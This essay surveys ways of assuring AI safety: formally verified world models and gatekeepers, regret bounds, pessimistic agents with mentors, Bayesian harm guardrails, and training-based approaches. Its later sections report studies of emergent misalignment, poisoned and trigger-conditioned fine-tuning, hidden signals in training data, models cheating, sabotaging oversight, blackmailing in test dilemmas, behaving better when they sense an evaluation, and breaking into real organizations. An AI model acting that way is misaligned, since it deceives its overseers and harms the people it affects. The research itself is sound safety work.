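If nobody can repair a machine after its first serious mistake, its makers need a guarantee before it has encountered most of the world it will work in. Researchers have recently tried two approaches. Some prove that the machine is safe in any world that fits a given description. Others let the machine learn what the world is like and prove that it will probably avoid disaster while it learns.

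### A world model inside the proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI's outputs and produces a proof that they satisfy the specification, or at least an upper bound on the probability that they don't. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

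The theorem for the hospital robot's speed limiter was about commands, so it needed no world model. But a theorem about whether the robot hurts a patient needs one to specify the class of environments it covers.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee relative to the world model. They also require the model to include every potential future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible. The verifier can't check this requirement, because it has no other description of the world to compare the model with.

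People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and proving the system safe for everything on the list. Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1 meter per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react to somebody nearby, and then brakes to a halt in 1 second. It covers 0.2 meters before braking and 0.5 meters while braking. If the model assumes only that nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second, a person can cover at most 2.4 meters in those 1.2 seconds. So if the robot reacts whenever somebody comes within 3.1 meters, it will have stopped before anyone touches it, whichever way they walk.

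This proof assumes that the sensors detect everyone at that distance and that nobody steps out of a doorway closer than that, but it doesn't predict what anybody will do. A child running at 4 meters per second would break the assumption about speed. The designers could raise the assumed maximum to 6 meters per second, but then the robot would have to react at 7.9 meters, and in a busy corridor it might hardly ever move.

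The most ambitious world models would be simplified versions of the laws of physics, with a proof that each simplification is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues think there is good reason to believe that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This partly answers Goertzel's worry about revisions of physics. They admit that even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to discover by observation.

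A world model can also allow for its own errors. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy provably satisfies its specification for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The risk compounds as it did with repeated rewrites. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the probability falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to come from experience with the model, because the proof can't supply it. One of their suggestions is to deploy a system for a limited time and stop it unless the verifier approves it again. Each certificate then covers fewer steps, but the total risk falls only if somebody improves the model between certificates.

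One objection is that the world is too complex to model adequately. Proponents of such guarantees answer that the model can include uncertainty, and that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair. They also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that accurate enough world models are possible. This argument has some force for scenarios in which an AI takes over by careful planning. But it doesn't apply to an AI that causes damage because it knows too little, and the accurate model might be one that only the AI can use.

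Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking it while the system runs. In the sunlit room, a second thermometer would have provided such a check. If observations stop fitting the model, a backup brings the system to a safe state, because simply switching it off could be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving car. But monitoring helps only if the mismatch shows up before the harm, and in the altered Game of Life the first sign of trouble was the block's disappearance, which was already the harm.

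This strategy offers a good answer to Wang's drift argument. The goals an AI has picked up from experience matter much less if a separate program blocks its harmful outputs, at least while the AI can't tamper with that program. To meet the ignorance argument, the strategy has to assume that the world model leaves out nothing important. The evidence argument still stands, and Dalrymple and colleagues in effect accept it by making the guarantee relative to a model.

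### Bridges, water and a drifting ship

In a critique published online in 2024, Andrew Dickson questioned whether anyone could make that assumption true. He did not expect strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He thought people might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that behavior over short periods. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for a prover to work with.

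Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied with the example of bridges. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely collapse because engineers have precise rules for safe designs and know when the rules apply. Somebody could write those rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and ask an AI for a design and a proof that the design follows the rules. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the AI or its owner.

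That would be a real advance, but the theorem would show only that the rules were followed. The evidence that such bridges stay up comes from experience, and another participant pointed out that this experience comes from engineers who wanted their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a fault the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, which was why he wanted proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries, though an adversary outside that class could still succeed.

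He also brought up the container ship that had recently lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter asked what anyone would prove about the ship's power supply. A proof about a model built from basic physics would be impossibly hard, while a proof about a circuit diagram would be trivial because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro conceded that designers can't prevent physical failures in general, but thought they could accurately bound the probability of failure and limit the damage. Calculating those bounds would require data about real generators and the people who maintain them.

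He was more confident about the laws of nature. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. A critic replied that people who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Scientists repeatedly need new measurements to get from one level of description to the next. He and the critic could both be right, since he was sure of the laws and the critic doubted the predictions, but a world model has to make predictions.

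Even when only software is involved, it can be hard to define "harmless". One programmer in the discussion thought it quite feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that the program's ordinary messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server would need a world model that includes the code of that server and of everything else the program might contact.

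Omohundro thought the critics were mostly arguing against uses, such as deciding which DNA sequences are safe, that he and Tegmark had not proposed as first steps. He and Tegmark mainly wanted software without security holes, hardware that resists tampering, and records that people can trust. Dickson's objections are much weaker against that plan. But the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro had co-written that year, include an AI that verifies the risk of DNA sequences and another that designs ways to stabilize the climate, so Dickson had reason to take the larger ambitions seriously.

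### What ARIA has funded

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that began in mid-2024. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the thinking behind it. Dalrymple believed that people would eventually be able to build models that humans could audit and that comprehensively captured the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. He thought formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, and hoped to use such an AI to produce solutions that people could certify one at a time. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas like energy grids, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

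It has since moved some way from that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled a competition to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper workflow. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids.

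Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she confirmed that £18 million had moved from training AI systems to building tools for modeling and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency dropped a planned funding call for AI in physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Earlier projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. They are now working with companies to test uses for the models.

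The mathematical side of the programme is larger. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven had closed. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. So far ARIA has reported mathematics, models and tools, but not an AI that works in the physical world under a quantitative guarantee.

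Also in August 2026, ARIA merged the research area that contained the programme into a broader one. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes trust as "the bottleneck to collective flourishing". According to ARIA's note on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the old area's remit continues in full and no active funding was affected, so the change was mostly administrative.

The earlier turn toward cybersecurity matters more here because a world of programs and messages is easier to describe than a hospital. Ammann reports that verified components have withstood sustained attack by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. She also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants tools that help people audit those. This is sensible, since many of the bugs in verified compilers and servers came from false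 assumptions.

### Regret and irreversible mistakes

A handwritten world model can't include what nobody has found out yet. Learning theory instead studies how much worse a learner performs because it has to learn.

The usual measure is *regret*. Let $V^*_T(e)$ be the expected total reward over $T$ steps for the best possible policy in environment $e$, chosen by someone who already knows that the environment is $e$. Let $V_T(e)$ be the learner's expected total. Then

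$$R_T(e) = V^*_T(e) - V_T(e).$$

A regret bound is a theorem that, for every environment $e$ in some class, the regret $R_T(e)$ after $T$ steps is at most $g(T)$, where $g$ grows more slowly than $T$. The average regret per step then shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the ramp works nine times out of ten and the lift six times out of ten, but the robot isn't given these rates. It tries each route 200 times and then keeps to the one that did better. The 200 trips by lift lose about 60 more parcels than the same number by ramp would. A standard inequality puts the chance that the lift looks at least as good as the ramp after these trials below one in 8,000. Keeping to the lift would lose nearly 30,000 extra parcels over 100,000 deliveries, but this is so unlikely that it adds fewer than four to the expected loss. The total regret is therefore below 64 parcels, or less than one in every 1,500 deliveries.

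So the robot does nearly as well as if it had known the better route from the start. It can do this because a failed delivery loses only one parcel and the robot can try the other route the next day.

Now suppose the robot has to choose between two corridors, one safe and one leading to an open lift shaft. The left corridor is fatal in world A, and the right one is fatal in world B. If the robot takes the safe corridor, it can deliver one parcel a day from then on. It must choose before it has any evidence about which world it is in.

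Let $p$ be the probability that it goes left. The robot has the same information in both worlds, so $p$ is the same in both. It is destroyed with probability $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B. These two numbers add up to 1, so

$$\max(p,\ 1-p) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In at least one of the worlds, the robot is destroyed with probability at least 1/2. A better design or a faster computer cannot change this. A robot that knew the world would deliver $T$ parcels in $T$ days, so the expected regret in that world is at least $T/2$, and the average loss is at least half a parcel per day however long the robot runs.

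Past experience doesn't help if it would have been the same in both worlds. Confidence doesn't help either, because a robot that is 99.9 percent sure it is in world A will go right and estimate its risk at one in a thousand, yet in world B it will fall down the shaft every time. If there are ten corridors and only one is safe, there are ten possible worlds, and in at least one of them the robot has at least a 90 percent chance of being destroyed.

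Evidence helps if the robot can get it without entering a corridor. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event that the robot could observe before choosing. The robot's probability of going left can differ by at most $d$ between the worlds. Its chances of destruction in the two worlds therefore add up to at least $1-d$, and the larger is at least $(1-d)/2$. For example, if a sign points to the safe corridor nine times out of ten in either world, $d$ is 0.8 and the larger chance of destruction is at least 0.1. A robot that follows the sign has a chance of destruction of exactly 0.1 in both worlds.

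### A fallback and a mentor

Suppose the robot can also stay in the lobby, which it knows is safe in both worlds, and hand over an average of half a parcel a day to people passing by. If it always does this, its chance of destruction is zero in both worlds. Its regret is still $T/2$, because a robot that knew the safe corridor would have delivered twice as many parcels. A safe fallback therefore protects the robot, but its regret keeps growing unless it learns which corridor is safe while it waits, perhaps by seeing a porter come back out of the left one.

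The robot could also ask the porter to choose. If she knows the building, the robot survives in both worlds, and once it has seen which corridor is safe, it never has to ask about that pair again. If it meets a new pair every day, it has to keep asking until it discovers a rule she follows.

Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound of this kind in 2019 (cited in Cohen and Hutter, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, 2020). Her bound allows for environments where some mistakes are permanent, if the learner has an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one.

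Neither remedy gets around the two-world argument. If the robot doesn't know whether the lobby is safe, it can't rely on the lobby any more than on a corridor, and a porter who has never seen the building can only guess.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealized agent that combines a mentor with deliberate pessimism. It starts with a list of possible worlds, each with a prior probability above zero, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The list can be infinite. At each step the agent takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds a fixed fraction $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then picks the policy that does best in the worst of those worlds:

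$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$, a number from 0 to 1, is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. Here is how this might work for the hospital robot, with invented values and only two policies to choose from.

| Possible world | Probability | Value of the ramp | Value of the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works as usual | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
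| The ramp is slippery | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The lift is faulty | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A robot that chose by average score would take the ramp, which averages 0.84 against the lift's 0.58. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two worlds and takes the lift, because the lift's worst case in those worlds is 0.60 and the ramp's is 0.10. With $\beta$ at 0.99, it considers all three worlds, and neither route has a worst case better than 0.10.

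Raising $\beta$ makes the agent more likely to ask its mentor. The agent draws a possible world and a possible mentor policy at random from its current beliefs, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks the mentor if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the mentor's value is 0.85 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.125 when $\beta$ is 0.95 and 0.375 when $\beta$ is 0.99.

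The two corridors are an extreme case. If the agent thinks worlds A and B are equally likely and $\beta$ is at least one half, it considers both, and each corridor has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks whenever its highest worst-case value is zero, so here it always asks. With $\beta$ below one half, it would consider only one of the two worlds and enter a corridor without asking.

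They prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Designers choose a class of events, limited by complexity, and can then set up the list of worlds and $\beta$ so that, for any event in that class, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is as close to 1 as they like. They don't have to specify in advance which events would be bad. If no one has ever flooded the hospital basement, the robot probably won't be the first to do so, even if its designers never thought about floods.

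This impressive result answers much of the ignorance argument in principle. It does not stop the agent from repeating a kind of harm that has happened before, or the mentor from causing a new kind. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor act rather than just supervise because a person might not recognize a dangerous plan, even one they would never carry out themselves.

The theorems assume that the true world is on the list. Cohen and Hutter point out that the list can be enormous, and that the assumption would be harmless if the list contained, roughly speaking, every world with computable odds. But no real computer could do the calculations for such a list. They accept this intractability in exchange for the result and hope that practical approximations will keep its benefits, but they have not shown that this is so. Wang's complaint about practical approximations to AIXI applies here too. Cohen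 and Hutter also mention experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they look too risky. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. The theories all fit the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability that an action will cause harm, the majority may outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate instead, that estimate will be at least as high as the true probability.

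Some theories are far less plausible than others, so the guardrail has to weight each theory's estimate by its probability. Let $P(\tau)$ be the current probability of theory $\tau$ and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm if $\tau$ is true. The guardrail finds the "cautious" theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximizes $P(\tau)\,h(\tau)$ and uses $h(\tilde\tau)$ as its bound. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.30 and 0.95. The products are 0.0009, 0.027 and 0.0095, so the bound is 0.30, while the average estimate is only about 0.04. A guardrail that blocks any action with a harm estimate above 0.05 would therefore block this one if it used the cautious theory, but allow it if it used the average.

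The bound is valid once the true theory $\tau^*$ has become the most probable one. By the choice of $\tilde\tau$,

$$P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*),$$

and since $P(\tau^*) \ge P(\tilde\tau)$, it follows that $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$. Bengio and colleagues show that if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory will almost surely take the lead at some point and keep it. But the theorem doesn't reveal when that point has come. If the third theory in the example were true, the real chance of harm would be 0.95 and the bound of 0.30 would be badly wrong.

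How long this takes depends on how much the theories' predictions of what the system observes differ. Suppose the ramp really works two times in ten, and a rival theory predicts nine in ten. Even if the odds begin at a million to one in favor of the rival, about ten attempts will typically reverse them. If two theories predict the same observations, however, the odds between them never change. The theorem excludes this case by requiring all the theories to be distinct, but the two corridors are an example of it until somebody walks into one.

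An AI that acts changes its surroundings, so its observations are usually not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues derive bounds that hold only with some chosen probability. The basic idea can be explained by a standard fact about Bayesian updating, that strong evidence against the truth is rare. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If the prior was one in a thousand and $\delta$ is 0.01, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the true theory always keeps a probability of one in 100,000 or more. A guardrail can therefore use the highest estimate of harm from any theory above that threshold. A smaller $\delta$ makes the bound more reliable but includes more far-fetched theories, so the guardrail may block nearly everything.

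### When the true world is not on the list

All this depends on the true theory having a prior above zero. If it isn't on the list, its prior is zero, and the guardrail will miss it even after checking every theory it has.

A June 2025 version of the paper weakens this condition somewhat. Bengio and colleagues note that for independent observations, the convergence result still holds when the truth is missing from the theories considered, but the probability concentrates on the theories nearest to the truth. These are the theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth, a measure of how much worse a theory predicts the data than the truth would.

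The nearest theory can still be wrong about harm. Suppose the ramp injures somebody on 1 percent of trips, but the list contains only a theory that puts the figure at 0.1 percent and another that puts it at 5 percent. The relative entropies are

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

for the optimistic theory and, by the same formula, about 0.025 for the other. With enough data, the system becomes nearly certain of the optimistic theory, and the guardrail's estimate of the danger is ten times too low. For a safety guarantee, a good approximation has to be good about harm in particular, even if harm is a tiny part of the data.

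Letting each hypothesis describe a set of worlds, rather than one exact world, also weakens the condition. For example, "Nobody in the corridor moves faster than 2 meters per second" describes a huge set of worlds, and the true world only has to be one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include this kind of uncertainty, which economists call Knightian, where people can list the possibilities but can't give them probabilities. Ammann has made it part of the mathematics that ARIA's theory projects are meant to provide. Broader descriptions make it more likely that one of them is true, but a system that has to be safe in every world they allow must also be more cautious.

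In an online exchange about such theories, a theorist proposed starting from general assumptions, such as that the world has simple fundamental laws and humans are approximately rational. The critic answered that realistic assumptions about biased humans are very hard to formalize. The theorist granted that a system could still be defeated by an attack its model left out, but thought working from a theory was much better than guesswork.

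Learning with guarantees is a stronger response to Wang's ignorance argument than a fixed world model is, because a system that doesn't know enough can wait, ask or refuse. But its guarantees depend on the assumptions that waiting is safe, that the mentor is competent, and that the hypotheses include the true world or one close to it in the ways that matter. Whether these assumptions hold in an actual hospital is an empirical question, so the evidence argument still applies.

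The drift argument doesn't apply to Cohen and Hutter's agent, because it recomputes its whole policy at every step. That requires unlimited computing power, which is assumed in the mathematics but which no intelligent system has under AIKR. The guardrail avoids the problem by judging actions without regard to the goals behind them. But it still has to learn what harm is, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing the data for that to future work.

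## Do education and testing give better assurance than proof?

Someone has to teach a guardrail what harm is before it can block harmful actions. Wang thought that AI safety would depend mostly on teaching, while Goertzel hoped for a science based on experiments with early systems. In 2012, neither could test these ideas on a general-purpose learner. Since then, researchers have trained language models on good and bad examples and recorded what the models learned.

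### Raising an AI

In Muehlhauser and Wang's dialogue, Wang wrote that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He compared designers to parents, who can't make sure they only have babies who will never become criminals. He thought an AI's intelligence comes mainly from its design and is morally neutral, but its goals change with experience, so making it moral mostly means controlling that experience, especially in its early years. He expected people to learn how to do this by working with "baby AGIs", as many parents learn by having children.

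Wang admitted that education "cannot guarantee safety" either. This follows from his own arguments, because the claim that a particular upbringing produces a safe AI is also empirical, and no teacher can control everything the system experiences.

Muehlhauser wasn't sure they disagreed about education. In the most promising approach to Friendly AI he knew of, the machine would also learn human values and then work out what people would want if they knew more.

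Goertzel put more weight on experiment. In his 2010 essay for the IEET, he proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, then studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. He also thought that interaction was probably the best way to give an AI human values, because people grasp their values mostly through practice and empathy. But he thought this process did not lend itself to guarantees. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel, he said that his own system, once finished, would be a "childlike mind", and that teaching it would matter as much as programming it.

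The plan's safety depends on the early systems being weak. Goertzel thought an AI was very unlikely to improve itself explosively before it had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected it to approach that level gradually. If he was wrong, the first experiment to go badly might leave no chance to run another.

A more recent version of this view sets a lower standard. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that people should expect no more of an AGI than they do of well-behaved humans and trained animals, which is behavior that is acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects. He thinks the qualities that make an agent useful, such as autonomy and creativity, also enable it to deceive and disobey, and that a lifetime of learning could erase any "factory settings" for good behavior.

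This may be a realistic standard, but "almost always" allows far more failures in a machine that serves millions of people. A person who has 20 encounters a day and behaves badly in one of every 10,000 does so about once every 500 days. An AI with the same rate and a hundred million conversations a day behaves badly about 10,000 times a day. Its copies also share the same faults, so they can all make the same mistake at once, which a town full of people rarely does.

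### What the readers made of the comparison

The reader who thought that raising an AI sounded very risky had already objected to Wang's comparison with children, complaining that people are terrible at educating children even though children have familiar drives and physical limits. This reader thought Wang had given a strong argument against funding safety research, because nobody should fund the impossible, but no argument against defunding AGI development.

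The reader who replied that most children turn out tolerably thought that an AI as good as the average person would be good enough. Apparently the same reader added that society educates clever people even though it can't predict what they will do with their knowledge. But society can take this risk partly because no clever person is much stronger than everyone else put together. Evolution has also shaped children's dispositions for life among other people, while a machine will have such dispositions only if its makers supply them.

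Another reader thought that an AI's teachers, unlike parents, could monitor its thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise it in a controlled virtual world. This is the best answer to the objection, and much of it has come true. Researchers can now give identical models different lessons and compare the results, which parents can't do with children.

### A lesson in insecure code

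A large language model learns to continue text by training on a large amount of writing. Its makers can then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly on subjects that weren't in the examples, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Their journal article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller account.

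They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every answer in the training set was code with a security hole, and none warned the user. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on new tasks more than 80 percent of the time. But it also began to recommend harmful or illegal acts, praise Nazi ideology and assert that AIs should enslave humans. On selected questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

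The controls help to explain this. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. These models seemed normal too. The researchers suggested that the change depended on the intention the answers appeared to reveal, which was malicious when the insecure code was slipped into somebody's software and helpful when the user had asked for it.

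Training on other kinds of bad data had similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models on bad advice about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned whichever subject the bad advice covered, but not when they were trained on good advice about the same subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones. The effect also appeared when the models produced their own answers and received only a score that rewarded inaccuracy.

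These results strongly support Wang's claim that experience shapes conduct. They also pose a problem for anyone who plans to shape conduct this way, because someone who tried to teach a model only bad car maintenance would get one that also suggests robbing a bank. The first results surprised even the researchers.

These results don't confirm Pei Wang's account of why learning systems drift. In NARS, a system acquires new goals by reasoning from old ones, whereas the change in these models looks more like a change of character. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity that were stronger in the misaligned models, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment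 with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text associated with such patterns in other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned the character from earlier training text, and training on bad code then strengthened it.

Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The effect was also weaker under more realistic conditions. When models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment, though they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight.

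### Can anyone steer the education?

If stories about villains can corrupt a model, it might help to train one on stories about well-behaved machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on the same general text but varied the text about AI. They then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of imaginary situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. This fell to 9 percent when about 1 percent of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. On questions from other sources, for which nobody had written matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

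Part of the effect survived later training. After all the models had received the same training in helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about *misaligned* AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after this later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to correct.

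How a model is taught also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic gave a model fictional dilemmas and tried to stop it from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation, which lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

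The researchers got even better results by training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, with careful answers based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. Although the AI in these conversations never had to resist a temptation itself, 3 million tokens (units of text) of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Anthropic also showed in a smaller experiment that reasons matter. It taught two models different explanations for the same preferences about cheese, then trained both on those preferences. The models generalized to different values on subjects such as art and politics.

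All this supports Wang's hope, because education can change a model's behavior a great deal, even in situations that the lessons left out. But teachers can't always see what a lesson contains. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned model that generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a person reading all of its training data would have found only numbers.

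### Good behavior until someone mentions fish

Wang and colleagues found that retraining on about 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on their questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that some of the misalignment returned when the questions included details resembling the bad training examples.

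In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poison, and the others were harmless. When a fifth of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The table compares this with three other kinds of training.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a reminder of the bad lessons |
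|---|---|---|
| One-fifth poisoned fish recipes, GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7%, on the fishing-trip question |
| One-fifth insecure code, the rest helpful chat, GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3%, when the answer must look like code |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41%, when the answer must look like code |
| Insecure code for teaching purposes, GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1%, when the question mentions a class |

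The last row qualifies one of the original controls. Having a good reason for writing insecure code protected GPT-4.1 from misalignment in ordinary conversation, but not when the conversation reminded it of its training. With the same reminder, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time. The third row is more encouraging, because 10,000 good examples removed nearly all the misalignment even with the reminder.

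Telling a model during training that it is supposed to misbehave, so that the training is less likely to change its general character, also has mixed results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler unless an instruction reminded them of the training. But even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters was enough of a reminder to make them claim to be Hitler at substantial rates. Models trained on the same data from different random starting points also behaved differently. After a harmless request to be funny when role-playing, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time.

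### What a clean test shows

Suppose a company asks the model with the poisoned recipes 10,000 ordinary questions and gets no bad answers. If each answer independently has a chance $p$ of being bad, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is below 5 percent unless $p$ is less than about 0.0003. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.03 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions are bad.

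Now suppose that 2 percent of the public's questions mention fishing, and that the model answers all of these as badly as it answered the one about the fishing trip. The overall rate is then

$$0.02 \times 0.087 = 0.00174,$$

or about 0.17 percent, nearly six times the company's limit. The statistics were correct, but they applied to questions drawn from the same source as the test. A theorem can fail in the same way when the world lies outside its class of environments. Tests do have one advantage, which is that they can reveal a danger nobody had thought of, if somebody happens to ask about fishing.

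Training a model against a test makes the test's results harder to interpret. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in their test, its score improved but its behavior on separate measures did not, so the test had become a worse measure of the model's character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

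A capable model may also notice that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The rate of secret rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made the models behave better, and could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

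Tests give less assurance the more reliably the model recognizes them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognizes every test, that chance is still 10 percent after it passes a thousand of them, because a trustworthy model would have passed them too. If it fails to recognize one test in ten and misbehaves in half of those, each test has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. After 100 independent tests without a failure, the chance that it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested falls to about 0.07 percent. Tests can therefore be useful without being perfectly disguised, as long as the model's failures to recognize them are independent. If every test in a set has the same artificial style, a model that recognizes one will probably recognize them all.

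The opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test, could be more harmful. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that people had misconfigured, so the testing itself caused the break-ins. If a model thought its targets were simulated, it was mistaken about the world, as in Wang's ignorance argument, and better goals alone might not have prevented the break-in. If it knew the targets were real and carried on, its goals or its training were also at fault.

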